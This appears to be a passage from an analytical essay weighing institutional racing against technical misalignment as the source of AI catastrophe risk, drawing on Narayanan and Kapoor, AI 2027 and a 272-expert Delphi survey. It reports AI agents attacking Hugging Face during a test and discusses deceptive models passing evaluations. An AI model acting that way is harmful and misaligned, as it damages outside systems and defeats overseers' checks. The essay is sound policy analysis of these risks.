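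This is a small sample, and officials could take a licence away from any company in it. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, researchers still disagree about how much harm these do, and regulators were slow to act. So rivalry seems most damaging when nobody can trace the harm to a company or penalise the company for it. Frontier AI development is closer to social media in this respect, since OpenAI did not discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

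The claim that people can change institutions sooner than they can solve the technical problem has the weakest support. Kapoor and Narayanan want ordinary institutions to deal with AI, yet in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) they admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures in the United States. At the time, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the argument about superintelligence support.

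Institutions also differ in how fast they can change. A company can adopt a stopping rule within days, and the European Union amended its AI Act in eight months. An agreement between the United States and China that each side could verify would take much longer, partly because some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet.

Technical research may be getting faster. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a proof by AI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. If AI becomes as good at alignment research as it is at mathematics, it might solve the technical problem before Congress passes a law. But a computer can check many of those proofs, while no comparable check can confirm that a model is aligned. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI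 as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both camps agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". So AI could produce alignment ideas much faster than anyone could tell which ones worked.

### Causes and levers

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be ambiguous. "Locating" a risk in institutions could mean that they cause it, or that changing them is the best way to reduce it. Rain causes floods, but a town that floods often should build a levee. Similarly, someone can believe that the danger comes from misaligned AI and still think a legal speed limit is the best thing to work on. The reverse is also possible, since the hypothetical chief executive's problem was her rival, but a faster technical fix would have let her stop and stay ahead.

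It is hard even to divide the blame when two causes make each other worse. The chances of catastrophe in this table are invented.

| Invented chance of catastrophe | Developers careful | Developers racing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy | 1% | 5% |
| Alignment hard | 10% | 60% |

Going from the best case to the worst adds 59 percentage points. If racing is added first, it contributes 4 points and hard alignment contributes 55, so racing accounts for 7% of the increase. If hard alignment is added first, it contributes 9 points and racing contributes 50, so racing accounts for 85%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 46 of the 59 points appear only when both causes are present, and the table gives no basis for assigning those points to either one. Averaging the two orders, as Gan does to divide the risk between the commercial contest and the hazard externality, would give racing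 46%. That is a reasonable convention for dividing a total, but a different convention would give a different share.

The table is more helpful for choosing what to change. Starting from the worst case, making developers careful lowers the risk by 50 points and making alignment easy lowers it by 55. The two add up to more than 59 because either change would prevent many of the same catastrophes. Since the two reductions are similar, the better choice depends mostly on the odds of achieving each. Suppose a sum of money has a 10% chance of making developers careful or a 2% chance of making alignment easy. Spending it on developers lowers the risk by 5 points on average, and spending it on alignment lowers it by 1.1. With the odds reversed, the figures are 1 point and 5.5. People who agree about every number in the table could still differ on where to put the emphasis because they disagree about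 these odds.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates based on a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

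For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

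| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. For governance failure, meaning regulation and oversight that do not keep up with AI, the chance without new safeguards was about 14%. The experts considered racing roughly as dangerous as misalignment and expected safeguards to reduce the danger from racing slightly more, which seems to support working on institutions first.

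The support is slight, because the difference is about two points, while the uncertainty around the 16.6% alone runs from 12% to 22%. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large fall might mean that a risk is easier to treat, that work on it has already started, or just that the risk was rated high enough at first to have room to fall. The second set of estimates also assumes that governments and companies make an effort, which for racing and governance failure comes close to assuming that part of the problem is already solved.

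Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 155 in governance failure, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Only nine members of the panel worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, so few can have helped decide whether to race. The experts had no tested forecasting record, and earlier research found that specialists like them often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The definition of catastrophe is also broad enough to include a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than the takeover in *AI 2027*.

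Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all estimates of this kind. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many, but there is no comparable record or precise model of AI catastrophes. They conclude that the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to disregard the precision of the estimates, but a weaker reason to ignore what the experts wrote about how the risks are connected.

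One expert traced quite severe scenarios to bad competitive dynamics, and another described governance failure as a direct cause of racing. A single disaster could therefore count under racing, governance failure and dangerous capabilities, so the percentages cannot be added together or used to work out how much each factor contributed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis from October 2026, addresses this overlap more directly. It lists competitive deployment among the paths to disaster but adds that competition "often operates through other mechanisms rather than as a separate initiating event". A race does damage only when it leads someone to test less, launch sooner, give a model more access, refuse to join in a shutdown or take some other harmful action. Competition is therefore an amplifier in most cases, though there are exceptions, such as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's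 nuclear deterrence example.

The analysis contains no data, so it cannot show how strong an amplifier competition is. In the invented table, racing raises the risk from 10% to 60% when alignment is hard, so an amplifier can matter a great deal. Still, treating competition as an amplifier sets a useful standard of evidence. Anyone who blames an accident on the race should be able to identify the test that a company skipped and show that it did so because of competition. For example, OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in July could reflect either competition or misplaced confidence in its repairs.

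### If every builder would fail

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would fail to control it, so a careful company would not be much safer. If they are right, the bottom row of the table might be 95% for careful developers and 99% for racing ones. Making developers careful would then lower the figure by only 4 percentage points. Emphasising the race could even do harm, because it would suggest that a responsible company with a long enough lead could safely go ahead.

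However, stopping everyone is itself a task for institutions. No company or laboratory result can do it alone. It would take laws, inspections and an enforceable agreement between rival states. Yudkowsky and Soares see the technology as the cause, but their conclusion requires more of governments than most proposals for a slowdown do. A slowdown can help even if a minor developer ignores it, but a ban has to hold everywhere if one failure is enough to kill everyone. If ten groups could build superintelligence and each independently had a 95% chance of obeying the ban, all ten would obey it only about 60% of the time.

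This reply shows that institutions would still matter, but it does not justify every form of emphasis on them. People who think careful developers can succeed will want audits, resident evaluators and a limit on speed, while those who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares may oppose the same audits because they think the project is doomed and audits make it look respectable. A ban would have to last until researchers found better methods, so its success would still depend on technical progress.

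Narayanan and Kapoor are at the other extreme. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might establish this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that misunderstands its instructions to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. But a deceptive system might do the minor jobs perfectly. They consider deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI to catch it.

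Although institutions can't discover by voting which of these views is correct, they decide what happens while nobody knows, for example by choosing who bears the burden of proof.

### If AI changes the world slowly

*AI 2027* depends on AI improving very quickly, and most of the institutional failures in it happen because people have weeks to make decisions that should take years. Narayanan and Kapoor think this premise is wrong. Their guide says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Deployment is slow because businesses have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Existing institutions therefore have many chances to intervene, even if AI begins to improve itself.

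Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race by adopting AI carelessly, since each would suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They note that countries had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. However, their essay excludes military AI, and in *AI 2027* an apparent military advantage is a major reason the President lets OpenBrain continue.

They object far more to the claims about speed than to the emphasis on institutions. They expect regulators, courts and employers to shape what AI does to society, and they want governments to focus on how people use AI rather than on the companies developing it.

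In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He wrote that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many obstacles lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. But they added that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

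In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find hardly any. In the joint essay that followed, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything top human experts can, and that if such AI arrived within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all. They all wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government and openness about safety measures. They thought a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic.

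A government could therefore adopt these measures without first deciding who is right about speed. The agreement does not extend to the pause in *AI 2040*. Speed matters much more there, because a pause gives up a great deal if the danger is decades away.

Events in 2026 have settled part of the dispute. The joint essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI made independent discoveries in mathematics within a year. METR's estimate that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research also suggests that some kind of feedback loop has begun.

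None of this directly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough should not make people more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model less sceptical. They predict that AI will affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly, and so far the American economy fits that prediction. They report that Thompson agreed with them about jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), because unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

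The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. It happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the agents, so slow adoption offered no protection. They could fairly answer that the damage was small and that better computer security is the right response. But the main danger in *AI 2027* also comes from a model that only its developer uses, and the developer can adopt it as fast as it likes.

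Their recent statements leave more room for this possibility. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. They described existing institutions as an important source of stability and said they also need "serious reforms".

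Whether the loop will continue is unknown. Genewein and colleagues expect that obstacles would eventually slow any such growth, but say nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. Governments will have time to learn from their mistakes if the obstacles appear soon. Otherwise, they will mostly have to rely on laws and agencies that already exist when the takeoff starts.

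### The people who choose to race

Talk of "the race" can make it sound as if nobody is responsible. Executives who chose to compete can say that they would like to slow down but that competition leaves them no choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause takes the executive's position as given. But somebody founded the company, raised the money and decided to work at the frontier, and each of those decisions added to the pressure that the company's executives now cite.

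The Delphi panel held AI developers responsible despite competition. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts' median responsibility score was 4 or 5 out of 5, both for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others.

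One expert thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", such as setting up a jointly owned insurance company that would hold its members to minimum safety standards. Another considered developers far more responsible if they lobbied against regulation. A third disagreed with the majority about governments, and compared holding them responsible for the risks of AI to blaming judges for crime.

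Explaining a decision by its incentives doesn't rule out blaming the person who made it. Whether the invented chief executive deserves blame depends on what reasonable alternatives she had. Stopping alone might have lost the company its lead and left a less careful rival in front, and it seems harsh to condemn her for refusing to do that. But she could have let in outside evaluators, told the government what her testers had found and supported a law that would bind her rivals too. These steps would have set the company back much less than stopping, and an executive who refuses them has a weaker claim that the race left her no choice. Blame can also change the incentives, for example if good staff refuse to join a reckless company.

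### Remedies that concentrate power

Emphasising institutions can lead to solutions that mostly benefit the state or the companies already at the frontier. Licences, mergers and exemptions from competition law make it easier to slow AI down but leave fewer people in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument against nonproliferation policies, which limit how many groups can obtain powerful AI. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers have the access needed for deep safety research.

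Narayanan and Kapoor believe this conflict is unavoidable, because containing a superintelligence would require central control, while protecting people from companies, criminals and governments that misuse AI requires spreading power and making AI widely available. They doubt that a compromise would work.

Thompson considers AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or uses emergency powers to bypass normal lawmaking. The President uses such powers in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. Kapoor and Narayanan expect extraordinary measures to grow. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so to keep dangerous abilities rare, a government would have to control releases and perhaps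 eventually research. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents from any source. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. These measures would be useful whether or not AI progress is fast, and they don't take power from anyone. They would also limit what a misaligned system of modest ability could do. Someone who expects superintelligence would doubt that better software in hospitals could hold it back for long, and resilience would not slow a race.

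The objection is much stronger against some institutional remedies than others. Protecting whistleblowers, making companies report how they use unreleased models and holding them liable for damage would give neither the state nor the largest companies much new power. The objection has moderate force against a common speed limit. But the mildest measures might not be enough to stop a race.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of stronger measures to say in advance how far they would go, such as whether they would ban downloadable models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers may travel. That is a fair demand, and it applies to Kapoor and Narayanan too. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how the two expect, which is hard without deciding beforehand what would justify a change. In 2025 they planned to turn their tests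 of AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform the world. The warnings would be more useful if governments had already agreed how to respond.
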